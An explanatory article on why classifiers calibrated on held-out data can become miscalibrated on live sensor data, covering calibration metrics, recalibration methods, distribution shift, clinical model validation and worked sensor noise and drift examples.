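# Why a well-calibrated classifier can be untrustworthy on live sensor data

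## What calibration means for a classifier fed by sensors

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. With sensor data, the classes might be "valve healthy" and "valve faulty", or the gestures of a person wearing motion sensors. Most classifiers also output a confidence, a number between 0 and 1 that users read as the probability that the predicted class is right. Calibration is the agreement between that number and the share of predictions that are correct on a stated dataset. If a classifier gives a hundred readings a confidence of 0.8 and eighty of those predictions are correct, it is well calibrated at that level. Al Haddad, Wang and Mielle (2025), in *UAC*, cite the need for accurate calibration as one reason fields with strict safety requirements have been slow to adopt AI for gesture detection.

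Calibration has a different meaning for measuring instruments. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of measurement, defines it as relating the known values of a measurement standard to what the instrument indicates, then using that relation to turn later indications into measurement results. *Air Sensor Collocation*, a page from the US environmental regulator, EPA, describes running an air sensor next to a reference monitor and correcting the sensor's raw data, since users often cannot adjust its settings. Sensor calibration is independent of probability calibration. A classifier can be wildly overconfident even if its thermometer is accurate to a tenth of a degree, and it can be well calibrated with a thermometer that reads two degrees high, provided the thermometer had the same error when the training data was collected.

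### From a reading to an action

In *When to Act*, Gaus, Ilg and Haeufle (2026) present a classifier for a device that assists people with tremor or ataxia, a disorder of coordination. The device has to support intended movements and leave involuntary ones alone. They tested the classifier on recordings of 32 people working in kitchens.

A hand tracker locates a hand in the video frame. Software computes the hand's velocity, rescales the values with statistics from the training data, and combines them with gaze and scene features 25 times a second. A small neural network takes two seconds of this data and outputs 21 raw scores (logits), one for each of 20 common verbs such as "reach" or "pour" and one for everything else. The softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, and the largest of these is the confidence. A recalibration step adjusts the confidence, and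 a gate compares the result with a threshold τ. If the adjusted confidence is at least τ, the device acts by pushing on a person's arm with a motor. If it is lower, the device does not act, even if the predicted verb is the same.

The threshold τ is meaningful only if the classifier's confidence is close to its accuracy. Suppose the two never differ by more than ε for predictions above τ. The predictions that trigger an action have an average confidence of at least τ, so at least a share τ − ε of those actions must be correct. If τ is 0.80 and ε is 0.05, at least three in four actions are correct.

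Costs usually determine the threshold for acting on a prediction. *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026) gives the standard rule for two classes: act when the probability exceeds C_FP / (C_FN + C_FP), where C_FP is the cost of a false alarm and C_FN the cost of a miss. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) uses the example of an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day costs 1 and getting wet without it costs 3, so the threshold is 1/4. If the forecasts are calibrated, the daily expected costs add up to the actual total. But if it rains on 40% of the days with a forecast of 0.2, following the rule means leaving the umbrella at home on those days, even though carrying it would cost less on average.

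### Measuring calibration

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the usual definition for the predicted class. Let Y be the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and P̂ the confidence. The classifier is perfectly calibrated if

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

The outer probability runs over the joint distribution of inputs and labels, so the definition has no content until somebody says which distribution that is. (A stricter version asks that the probabilities of all classes match, including those of the classes that lost.)

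Nobody can check this equation exactly with finite data, because few predictions share precisely the same confidence. The common workaround is to sort predictions into M groups of similar confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / n) × |accₘ − confₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in group m, n the total, accₘ the share of correct predictions in the group and confₘ its mean confidence. Take an invented classifier that has labelled 1,000 stretches of vibration data from a pump:

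| Confidence group | Predictions | Mean confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 0.60 | 130 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 300 | 0.80 | 216 | 0.72 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 440 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.035 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.069. The first group is underconfident and the other two are overconfident, but these errors do not cancel because the formula takes absolute values. ECE is still an average, so it can be smaller than the gap in a particular group. If this classifier drove a gate that acts on the upper two groups, the ε in the guarantee above would be 0.08, the larger of their two gaps. ECE also depends on the grouping. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width, while other researchers use 100 groups of equal size. With few predictions per group, the ECE estimate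 is subject to sampling error.

A reliability diagram plots the same information, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, every point falls on the diagonal. In the pump example, the first point lies above the diagonal, at (0.60, 0.65), and the other two lie below it, which indicates overconfidence. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many predictions each point represents, so a large gap may come from only a handful of cases.

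The Brier score needs no groups. For a yes-or-no event it is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

Brier = (1/n) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. With several classes, one adds up the squared differences over all of them. Lower is better. The score covers two things at once, and the pump table can separate them. Take "the prediction is correct" as the event, and give each prediction the mean confidence of its group. The Brier score is then 0.164. The squared gaps between confidence and accuracy contribute only 0.005 of this. The remaining 0.159 is there because each group mixes right and wrong predictions that the classifier cannot tell apart, and specialists call it refinement error.

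*CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of recalibration methods over nearly 2,000 experiments, ranks the methods by Brier score because no function applied to a classifier's outputs afterwards can lower the refinement error. Any improvement in the score therefore has to come from better calibration, and the score penalizes a method that damages the classifier's ability to discriminate. ECE does not penalize this damage, so a forecaster who always states the base rate gets a value near zero.

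### Fitting a recalibration and testing it

Recalibration leaves the trained classifier unchanged and fits a small function that maps its scores to better probabilities. Fitting needs labelled examples that the classifier did not train on, because its scores on training data give a biased picture of its reliability. Testing needs a further set, because the fitted function will look better than it is on the examples used to fit it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) fitted its recalibration on a random fifth of the validation images of ImageNet, a standard image collection, and measured calibration on the other four fifths.

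Such a random split is risky for sensor data because neighbouring stretches of a recording are nearly identical. In *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system*, Basora, Bocquet-Nouaille and colleagues (2025) worked with simulated signals from the valves of a rocket engine. They divided whole valve movements among the training, calibration and test sets before cutting them into short windows. Gaus and colleagues similarly kept each person's recordings within a single set.

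Three recalibration methods come up again and again. Temperature scaling divides all the raw scores z₁, …, z_K by one positive number T before the softmax:

q = maxₖ [ exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T) ]

The fitting step picks the T that makes the labels in the calibration data most likely. Raw scores of 2, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.67 without scaling and 0.51 with T = 2, so a gate with a threshold of 0.6 would switch from acting to holding. Scaling never changes the order of the classes, so accuracy stays the same.

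Platt scaling, which is older and meant for two classes, passes a single score through a logistic function with a fitted slope a and offset b:

q = 1 / (1 + exp(−(az + b)))

Isotonic regression sorts the calibration examples by score and, without assuming a particular curve, finds the non-decreasing step function closest to the observed outcomes in squared error. When a group of higher scores is less accurate than the group just below it, the procedure merges the two and assigns their combined accuracy to both.

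On the kitchen recordings, the raw network had an ECE of 0.403. It was right about 40% of the time, so if it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was around 0.8. Temperature scaling reduced the ECE to 0.071, Platt scaling to 0.085 and isotonic regression to 0.039, with almost no change in accuracy. The isotonic result deserves some caution because Berta and colleagues found that step functions do well on grouped ECE, which favours them by construction. Step functions also often made the Brier score worse, partly because each step gives all the scores on it the same value. Smooth functions beat stepwise ones in that comparison. Temperature scaling is probably still the most widely used method, but newer variants with a few more parameters and careful regularisation generally beat it.

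Temperature scaling became the standard calibration method for neural networks after a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. Research from 2005 had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues showed that the deeper networks of 2017 no longer did, with an expected calibration error (ECE) typically between 4% and 10% on image and document collections. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, cut the ECE from 16.5% to 1.3% for one 110-layer network that sorted small images into 100 classes. Guo and colleagues stated that they assumed the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

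### When the data change

Any departure from that assumption is a distribution shift, and there are three basic kinds. In a covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes while the probability of each label, given the input, stays the same. When a car drives into fog, its camera produces far more grey, low-contrast frames, but any particular frame is as likely to contain a pedestrian as before. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) discusses two studies of object detectors under shift, one of which used fog. Both studies set their thresholds on validation data that resembled the training data and kept them unchanged under the shift, so neither can guarantee a rate of missed objects in the new conditions.

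In a label shift, the proportions of the classes change while the inputs typical of each class stay the same. Faults made up 75% of the valve data on which Basora and colleagues developed their classifier, but 15% of the data in their final test. The overall odds of a fault therefore fell from 3:1 to 3:17, a factor of 17. By Bayes' rule, a pure label shift would reduce the odds for every window by the same factor. A fault probability of 0.90 that was correct on the development data should then be about 0.35 in the final test, even though the valve and its sensors have not changed.

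A concept shift is a change in the probability of a label given the same input. Miech, Stanton and colleagues (2023) placed twelve low-cost nitrogen dioxide sensors beside a reference monitor several times between April and October 2021 in Phoenix, Arizona. They found that a sensor calibration based on the first two weeks would not remain accurate through the city's variable summer conditions. If a classifier used the raw signal from such a sensor to label the air as over or under a legal limit, a signal that meant "under" in April might mean "over" in July. The failure of sensor calibration would then cause a failure of probability calibration. Sensor drift, the gradual change in an instrument's response to the same physical quantity, causes concept shift in the same way.

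The types of shift are less distinct than their definitions suggest. If the air classifier also received temperature and humidity as inputs, part of its concept shift would become a covariate shift. Real changes also occur together. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) examines chest X-ray data in which the scanner, the patient population and the prevalence of disease all change at once.

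Even before any of this happens, a live stream differs from a test set because its readings depend on one another. Basora and colleagues cut their signals, sampled 1,000 times a second, into windows of 100 readings that start 10 readings apart, so each window shares 90% of its readings with the next. One second of signal yields 91 windows, which provide far less evidence than 91 independent cases would. They acknowledge that their samples violate the independence assumption behind their alarm for unfamiliar data, which is nominally guaranteed to recognise 99% of familiar windows.

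Live conditions also persist from one frame to the next. A random test set mixes foggy frames with clear ones, but a car driving through fog for half an hour records only foggy frames. A classifier that is overconfident in fog will then be overconfident many times in a row, even if it is well calibrated on average over a year of driving.

Labels for live data also arrive late or never. European launchers currently rely on analysis after the flight, so engineers would confirm a valve fault long after an onboard system had to respond to it. The sensors in Phoenix could be compared with a true value only while they stood next to the reference monitor. ECE compares confidence with accuracy, and on a live stream the confidence is available immediately, but nobody can compute the accuracy until labels arrive.

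## The view that calibration holds only for the data it was measured on

Until labels arrive, people running a classifier on live sensor data have only its calibration on held-out data to judge it by. One view is that this measurement is evidence about the held-out data and nothing else, because calibration is a property of a classifier on a particular dataset, and the live data is a different dataset. Supporters of this view can accept that a classifier sometimes stays calibrated in use.

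When a well-calibrated classifier gives a confidence of 0.80, the chance of a correct prediction averages 80% over all the inputs that receive that confidence. The classifier may be almost certain to be right on some of these inputs and have only a 50% chance on others. The average depends on the proportion of each kind, which can change after deployment.

### How the mix of inputs changes calibration

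Take an invented classifier that labels objects in front of a vehicle and gives every one of them a confidence of 0.80. It is much better with near objects than with far ones:

| Objects | Chance of a correct label | Share of held-out data | Share of live data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.95 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Far | 0.50 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

On the held-out data, the classifier's accuracy is 2/3 × 0.95 + 1/3 × 0.50 = 0.80, which matches its confidence, so it is perfectly calibrated. If the vehicle then moves from city streets to open country and the shares of near and far objects reverse, the accuracy falls to 1/3 × 0.95 + 2/3 × 0.50 = 0.65, while the confidence stays at 0.80. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.15. No object has become harder to recognise, so this is a pure covariate shift. A gate with a threshold of 0.80 acts on every object in both settings, and the share of its actions that are wrong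 rises from 20% to 35%. Recalibration based only on confidence cannot correct this in advance, because it must give near and far objects the same value.

Deriving the general result takes three steps. Let s(x) be the confidence at input x, and c(x) the chance that the predicted class is correct there. Let w(x) be the density of x in the live data divided by its density in the held-out data, so w(x) is above 1 for inputs that are more common in the live data. Under covariate shift, c(x) is the same for live and held-out data. Each average below is over the held-out inputs with confidence s(x) = v.

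If the classifier is calibrated on the held-out data, then

E[c | v] = v.

The live accuracy at this confidence is an average over the same inputs, with each one weighted by how much more or less common it has become:

live accuracy at v = E[w·c | v] / E[w | v].

The denominator is there because the total share of inputs at level v may have changed too. Subtracting v, which equals E[c | v], gives

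live accuracy − v = (E[w·c | v] − E[w | v]·E[c | v]) / E[w | v] = Cov(w, c | v) / E[w | v].

In the vehicle example, w is 1/2 for near objects and 2 for far ones. E[w | v] is 1 and E[w·c | v] is 0.65, so the covariance is 0.65 − 0.80 = −0.15, which matches the direct calculation. (If the classifier was already miscalibrated on the held-out data, the formula gives the change in accuracy at level v, and the old error comes on top.)

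So the size of a shift is a poor guide to how much it harms calibration. The effect depends on which inputs become more common among those with equal confidence. If they are the ones the classifier more often gets wrong, the covariance is negative and the classifier becomes overconfident. One would expect this if developers collected their data in easier conditions than those in actual use. If the vehicle instead met only near objects, accuracy would be 0.95 and the classifier would be underconfident.

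The damage is also limited, because the live accuracy at a given confidence must lie between the lowest and highest c(x) at that confidence. In the example, it can be anywhere from 0.50 to 0.95. This range exists because inputs with the same score can have different true probabilities. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) explains that the variance of those probabilities around their mean is the grouping loss. The vehicle classifier has a grouping loss of 0.045, even though its ECE on the held-out data is zero. *Beyond calibration* (2022) gives further examples of accurate, calibrated classifiers with a high grouping loss. A low ECE therefore does not show that a classifier is safe from a change in the mix.

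All this assumes that every kind of live input also occurs in the held-out data. For an input that does not, computing w(x) would require dividing by zero. The held-out average does not include the classifier's accuracy on such inputs, so calibration on the held-out data does not constrain that accuracy.

Roitberg, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Is my Driver Observation Model Overconfident?*, measured how much calibration can vary within a single classifier. They used camera recordings of people in cars doing 34 activities, from sitting still (2,797 examples) to taking a laptop out of a backpack (19 examples). After temperature scaling, one of their video networks had a test ECE of 7.0% on the more common half of the activities and 32.4% on the rarer half. The ECE over all activities was 8.6%, close to the figure for the common activities because they make up most of the data. If drivers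 did the rare activities more often, as they might in a car that mostly drives itself, the overall ECE would probably rise without any change to the network.

The comparison overstates the problem somewhat, because Roitberg and colleagues sorted the examples by their true activity. Even an ideal classifier would assign more probability to common activities in ambiguous cases, so it would look overconfident on a test set that contained only rare activities.

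### Covariate shifts that do no harm

If c(x) is constant among the inputs at each confidence level, the covariance is zero however the mix of inputs changes. For a calibrated classifier, this means that its confidence equals its chance of being correct on every input. Suppose the vehicle classifier gave near objects 0.95 and far ones 0.50. When the shares reversed, its average confidence and accuracy would both fall from 0.80 to 0.65, and it would remain calibrated at both levels. This version predicts the same labels as the original and has the same held-out ECE of zero, so accuracy and ECE alone could not show which of the two would stay calibrated in open country.

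van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, proves a theorem to this effect for medical models with a yes-or-no outcome. A perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated when the mix of patients changes, provided the probability of the outcome given the inputs stays the same and the new patients fall within the range of the old ones. But "perfectly calibrated" has a demanding meaning in the theorem: the model must give the true probability at every input. The paper's own definition of calibration is the usual one, an average over inputs with the same score. The original vehicle classifier meets that definition and fails the theorem's condition. So it would be a mistake to cite the theorem as proof that a model with a good reliability diagram is safe under covariate shift. van Amsterdam also notes that if a model's error varies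 with the input, its average calibration will generally change.

Exact probabilities are sufficient but not necessary for the relation between score and outcome to survive a covariate shift. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, proved that the relation survives if and only if the inputs with a given score have the same average true probability before and after the shift. This is the same as a covariance of zero. In their example, a single measurement X is centred on −0.5 in the old data and +0.5 in the new, and both the score and the true probability depend only on how far X is from zero. At X = 1 and X = −1, the score is 0.75 and the true probability is 0.5. The shift makes X = 1 more common than X = −1, but the true probability is the same at both, so the classifier is as overconfident at a score of 0.75 as it was before.

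These results show that covariate shift does not always destroy calibration, but they are hard to rely on in practice. With continuous sensor readings, hardly any input occurs twice, so nobody can observe c(x) directly. Developers can check accuracy within groups, such as near and far objects, if they think of the right groups and have labels for them, though which groups are right is disputed. A group that nobody thought to check can still cause miscalibration when the data shifts.

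### Changes in what a reading means

Concept shift defeats even a classifier with exact probabilities. Let c(x) be the chance of a correct prediction on the held-out data, as before, and c′(x) the chance in live use. If the confidence was exactly c(x) at every input, then

live accuracy − v = the average of c′(x) − c(x) over live inputs with confidence v.

(For a classifier that was calibrated only on average, the covariance term is also added.) A fixed classifier always gives the same output for the same input. If the meaning of a signal changes between April and July, as with the air sensors in Phoenix, no single output is right in both months. More training data from April would not help. The only fixes are to change the classifier or to give it an extra input that distinguishes the two situations.

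Label shift has the same effect. In the rocket-engine example, a correct fault probability of 0.90 became far too high once faults were rarer. A simulation by van Amsterdam shows that a model can lose its calibration this way and still rank cases as well as before. The simulation uses a measurement that is normally distributed with a mean of 0 in healthy people and 1 in ill people, with the same spread in both groups. In a screening programme 20% of people are ill, and in a hospital 50% are. The model's calibration changed between the two settings, but its AUC, the chance that a random ill person receives a higher score than a random healthy one, stayed the same.

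van Amsterdam derives a rule from this. When a model predicts an effect from its causes, such as a later heart attack from age and cholesterol, a new mix of patients should leave calibration intact. When it infers a cause from its effects, such as a disease from its symptoms, a new mix means a different share of ill people, and calibration should change. Most sensor classifiers belong with the second kind, because a worn valve causes an abnormal signal and a pedestrian causes a pattern of pixels. If the rule is right, they should lose calibration whenever the proportions of the classes change, even with sensors in perfect order.

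Little data supports the rule so far. Van Amsterdam tested it on a published review of prediction models for cardiovascular disease, which included 1,170 tests of 342 models on new patients. As the rule predicts, the variance of changes in AUC was larger for models that forecast an outcome than for models that diagnose a condition, by a factor of about eight. But only 11 of the models were diagnostic, and the review contained no calibration figures. The half of the rule about calibration is therefore supported only by the mathematics and the simulation.

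### The first large test

By 2019, several methods existed for improving the confidence values of neural networks, but researchers had mostly tested them on data like the training data. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran what was, to their knowledge, the first rigorous large-scale comparison of these methods under distribution shift. Their results describe the networks of that time, and some later models behave differently.

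They used two image datasets, CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, and ImageNet. They trained networks of 20 and 50 layers in the ordinary way, then tested them on images with 16 types of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of intensity, which gave 80 distorted versions of each test set. They also used an advertising dataset of 37 million examples, where the task is to predict whether somebody clicks on an ad. They simulated shift in this dataset by replacing categories in the input with random ones, increasing the rate of replacement in steps.

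The table gives the ECE over the shifted versions of each dataset for three of the methods: an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data, and an ensemble of networks, each trained from a different random starting point.

| Data | ECE over shifted versions | Ordinary network | Temperature scaling | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 |
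| CIFAR-10 | Upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet | Median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | Upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 |
| Ad clicks | Median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 |
| Ad clicks | Upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 |

Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased. Temperature scaling gave good calibration on the unshifted test images and under mild distortion, but its error grew considerably under stronger distortion. This is not surprising, since it divides the scores by the same number however blurred the image is. Compared with no recalibration, fitting the correction to the old data still helped on the images but did some harm on the ad data. Ovadia and colleagues concluded that better calibration on ordinary test data does not usually carry over to shifted data. They recommended ensembles, which did best on most measures, with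 exceptions in the ad-click data.

They also tried a case in which some inputs have no correct label. They trained classifiers to recognise DNA sequences from ten classes of bacteria and tested them on a mixture that included sequences from sixty other classes. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9 were correct.

These results support the view that calibration on held-out data does not guarantee calibration on other data. They are a weaker test of the explanation in terms of covariance. A clean test set contains almost nothing like a heavily blurred photograph, so the ratio w(x) is enormous or undefined, and the held-out calibration never covered such inputs. The experiment also used artificial distortions of stored images, whereas a live sensor may change in several ways at once.

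The results also count against an extreme version of the view. On a quarter of the distorted versions of CIFAR-10, temperature scaling left an ECE of 0.022 or less, which most users would accept. Calibration measured on one dataset can therefore hold on another, but the developer has no way to know beforehand whether it will.

### The same position in medical statistics

Medical researchers came to a similar conclusion from practical experience. A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease or will have some outcome, usually from a handful of measurements. Before doctors use one, researchers are supposed to test it on patients from another place or period, which they call external validation. A model that passes often gets the label "validated". Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) argue in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*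 that no model ever deserves this label, because patients and the ways of measuring them differ between places and change over time.

Calibration can vary widely between places. One model for predicting death in hospital from COVID-19 was tested on 24 groups of patients from 16 countries. Overall, there were 0.65 deaths for every death the model predicted. For a new group of patients, the 95% prediction interval for this ratio ran from 0.23 to 1.89, so the model might predict more than four times as many deaths as occurred, or only about half as many. A single external validation would have given only one ratio, without showing how much it varies between groups.

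The second reason is the most relevant to sensors. Van Calster and colleagues describe a neural network that detected hip fractures in X-ray images with an AUC of 0.78. When researchers compared fracture and non-fracture cases matched on patient characteristics and on hospital variables such as the scanner model, the AUC fell to 0.52, barely better than chance. The network's performance seems to have come largely from the circumstances in which the images were taken. This example concerns the ranking of patients, not calibration, but probabilities that depend on such circumstances are unlikely to stay correct in a hospital that uses its scanners differently. A model's performance can also get worse when the measurements in use are more precise than those in the development data.

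For change over time, the best example is EuroSCORE, a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers compared its predictions with the outcomes of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011:

| | Average predicted mortality | Observed mortality |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the period | 5.6% | 4.1% |
| End of the period | 7.6% | 2.8% |

The model overestimated the risk by a factor of 1.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end. Two kinds of shift seem to have contributed. A fixed model's average prediction can rise only if its inputs change, and by the end the patients were older on average and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Fewer of them died, however, and the researchers mention improvements in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare. If those improvements explain the fall, patients with the same recorded risk factors had become less likely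 to die, which is a concept shift. The AUC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so anyone who monitored only the model's ability to rank patients would have missed the growing overestimate.

A more complicated model would probably not have avoided the problem. Van Calster and colleagues also cite a study of kidney injury in US veterans' hospitals, in which researchers developed several models on patients from 2003 and tracked their performance until 2012. All the models, including neural networks, increasingly overestimated the risk, while their AUC stayed around 0.75. The rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period.

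Using a model successfully can make it miscalibrated. If a model identifies high-risk patients and doctors then treat them effectively, fewer of them suffer the predicted outcome, and the model appears to have overestimated their risk. A fault detector that prompts early repairs would appear to overestimate the risk of failure for the same reason.

Van Calster and colleagues still want more validation, in more places, followed by regular monitoring and updating of models. They accept that good results from tens of locations with little variation between them would be "an important and reassuring finding", but point out that even this would not guarantee performance in the next location or in the future.

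Taken literally, their title claims little, since no finite amount of testing can guarantee how anything will perform in future. The article's numbers are more important, because they show errors large enough to change medical decisions. This is probably why few people have rejected the article outright. Most of the debate has been about what to do instead.

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023), in *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced with recurring local validation*, cite the article and go further, proposing that each hospital test a model on its own patients before using it and repeat the test at intervals. At first the model would run silently while staff recorded its outputs and compared them with what happened to the patients. Mansmann and Ön (2025), in *The validation of prediction models deserves more recognition*, accept that validation never ends, but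 are more concerned that researchers seldom start it. They think researchers with small datasets should consider testing an existing model before developing another. La Roi-Teeuw, van Royen and colleagues, in *Don't be misled*, argue that external validation is often neither sufficient nor necessary before a model goes into use.

The main alternative appeared two months before Van Calster's article. In *Targeted validation*, Sperrin, Riley and colleagues (2022) agree that calling a model "valid" in general is meaningless, but they think a model can be valid for a particular population and setting. If developers build a model for one hospital in Manchester using a large, representative dataset from that hospital, a careful test on the same data may be enough, and results from other hospitals would add little.

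The two positions are close. Van Calster and Sperrin both co-wrote a later guide, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* (Collins, Dhiman and colleagues, 2024), which states that a model "can never be proven to be always valid" and that nobody should expect it to be. *From bedside to bench*, a paper on clinical predictive AI, likewise holds that no tool is ever fully validated.

For a sensor classifier, the approach of Sperrin and colleagues is the more useful of the two, because developers can use it to decide which data to collect. If a fault detector will run on one type of pump in one plant, its held-out data should come from those pumps, under the loads and in the seasons in which it will operate. A good ECE on such data is real evidence about the detector's first weeks of use. Sperrin and colleagues concede that it cannot be more than that, since every model is used after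 it is validated.

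## How noise, drift and changed conditions alter calibration

After deployment, a sensor may become noisier or drift. Someone may move or replace it, and the weather around it will change. These changes affect the classifier's confidence and accuracy in different ways and need different corrections. Most of these differences appear in an example simple enough to calculate exactly.

### A sensor with two states

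Suppose a sensor measures a quantity that is +1 when a machine is in state A and −1 when it is in state B. The two states are equally common. Each reading x is the true value plus Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds of state A are the ratio of the two bell curves at x:

exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2) = exp(2x)

The probability of A is therefore sigmoid(2x), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)). The classifier outputs this probability. It predicts A when x is positive and B when x is negative, with a confidence of sigmoid(2|x|). Its accuracy and mean confidence are both 84%. Because it gives the true probability at every reading, it meets the demanding condition in van Amsterdam's theorem, and a covariate shift cannot harm its calibration.

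Changes in the sensor can. Ma and Xiao (2026), in *RASC*, a method for correcting arrays of temperature sensors, describe a reading as the true value times a gain, plus an offset, plus noise. With a gain of g, an offset of b and noise of standard deviation σ, the calculation above gives

correct probability of A = sigmoid(2g(x − b)/σ²)

The classifier keeps using g = 1, b = 0 and σ = 1. If the actual value of any of these changes, the same reading has a different meaning, which is a concept shift. The table shows what happens to the unchanged classifier.

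| Change in the sensor | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Correct probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 84% | sigmoid(2x) |
| Noise doubled | 69% | 88% | sigmoid(x/2) |
| Noise halved | 98% | 85% | sigmoid(8x) |
| Offset of 1 | 74% | 86% | sigmoid(2x − 2) |
| Signal halved, noise unchanged | 69% | 80% | sigmoid(x) |
| Signal and noise both doubled | 84% | 92% | sigmoid(x) |

### Noise

Doubling the noise spreads the readings out, so more of them fall on the wrong side of zero and accuracy drops to 69%. More readings also fall far from zero, where the classifier is most confident, so its mean confidence rises to about 88%. At a reading of 2, the classifier gives state A a probability of 0.98, but the correct value is 0.73. Because it is overconfident at every reading except zero, its ECE equals its mean confidence minus its accuracy, about 0.19.

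Temperature scaling with T = 4 fully corrects the probabilities, because it changes the classifier's logit from 2x to x/2, the correct value under the extra noise. It can't improve accuracy, because the extra noise has destroyed information. No classifier using only the reading can be right more than 69% of the time.

The repair still matters a great deal to a gate that acts only on confident predictions. With a confidence threshold of 0.8 and the original noise, the gate acts on 67% of readings and is right in 93% of those cases. After the noise doubles, it acts on 76% and is right in only 74% of those cases. The new temperature reduces the share it acts on to 22% and raises its accuracy on those readings to 86%.

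The correct temperature here is σ², the new noise variance. Data from before the change contain no information about σ², so a temperature fitted on them would be 1 and would leave the predicted probabilities unchanged.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) found the same problem in a much more complicated setting. The study used 16 encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, and trained a simple classifier on top of each to label satellite and aerial images from four collections. It then added five levels of simulated detector noise to the test images. The noise represented the effects of both the random arrival of light at the detector and the electronics that read it out.

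On clean images, average accuracy was 0.84 and average expected calibration error (ECE) was about 0.04. At the third noise level, accuracy was 0.15 and seven of the 16 classifiers had an ECE above 0.6. At the fifth, accuracy was 0.08, close to guessing. Nearly all the miscalibration was overconfidence. Lehmann and colleagues had fitted a temperature for each classifier on 400 clean images, but this could not correct the miscalibration caused by noise.

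A noisy image is visibly noisy, whereas a reading of 2 from the two-state sensor looks the same whether the sensor is noisy or not. A network could therefore in principle lower its confidence on noisy images, but these networks did not lower it nearly enough. Lehmann and colleagues offer a hypothesis to explain this, based on a correlation across 15 encoders. The internal representation changed less under corruption in encoders trained on satellite or aerial images than in those trained on everyday photographs. Highly confident errors on images whose representation had changed a lot made up 14% of test images for the satellite and aerial encoders, against 6% for the others.

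They also ranked the classifiers by ECE on clean images and again under simulated cloud. At the third level of cloud, the two rankings had a correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.07, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This number is imprecise because it comes from only 16 classifiers, but the correlation also weakened as noise and motion blur became more severe. Choosing the classifier with the best calibration on held-out images would have gained almost nothing once the images got worse.

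### Offset drift

If the noise returns to 1 and every reading is offset by 1, state A produces readings around 2 and state B readings around 0, but the classifier still puts its boundary at 0. It recognises 98% of the A cases and only half of the B cases. Its accuracy is therefore 74%, while its mean confidence is 86%.

That average combines overconfidence in A with underconfidence in B. When the classifier predicts A, its mean confidence is 89%, but it is right 66% of the time. When it predicts B, its mean confidence is 77%, and it is right 96% of the time. Changing the temperature cannot fix this, because at a reading of 0 every temperature gives A a probability of 0.5, while the correct value is 0.12.

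Platt scaling can correct a sensor offset. Applied to the score 2x with a slope of 1 and an offset of −2, it gives sigmoid(2x − 2), which is correct everywhere. It also moves the boundary to x = 1, which restores accuracy to 84%. Full recovery is possible because the sensor offset destroys no information. The correction divides the odds of A by e², or about 7.4, at every reading. A label shift changes the odds in the same way, just as the rarer faults in the rocket-valve data divided the odds of a fault by 17.

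How much an offset matters depends on how far apart the classes are and how noisy the sensor is. A 16-by-16 array of temperature sensors that Ma and Xiao studied gives a realistic example of how large offsets can be. The manufacturer had adjusted the sensors to within ±0.1°C, but once the array was on a circuit board, their average readings differed by up to 0.569°C. That is nearly three times the 0.2°C difference that the tolerance allows between two sensors, which seems a fairer comparison than Ma and Xiao's figure of about five times the factory specification.

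They attribute the excess to mechanical stress from soldering, uneven heat loss at the edges of the grid, humidity, and a slow migration of metal inside the chip. They had no independent thermometer, so the conclusion assumes that the true temperature varies smoothly across the grid. Some of the differences near the edges could be real temperature differences. The recording lasted only half an hour, so it shows an accumulated error but not the rate of drift.

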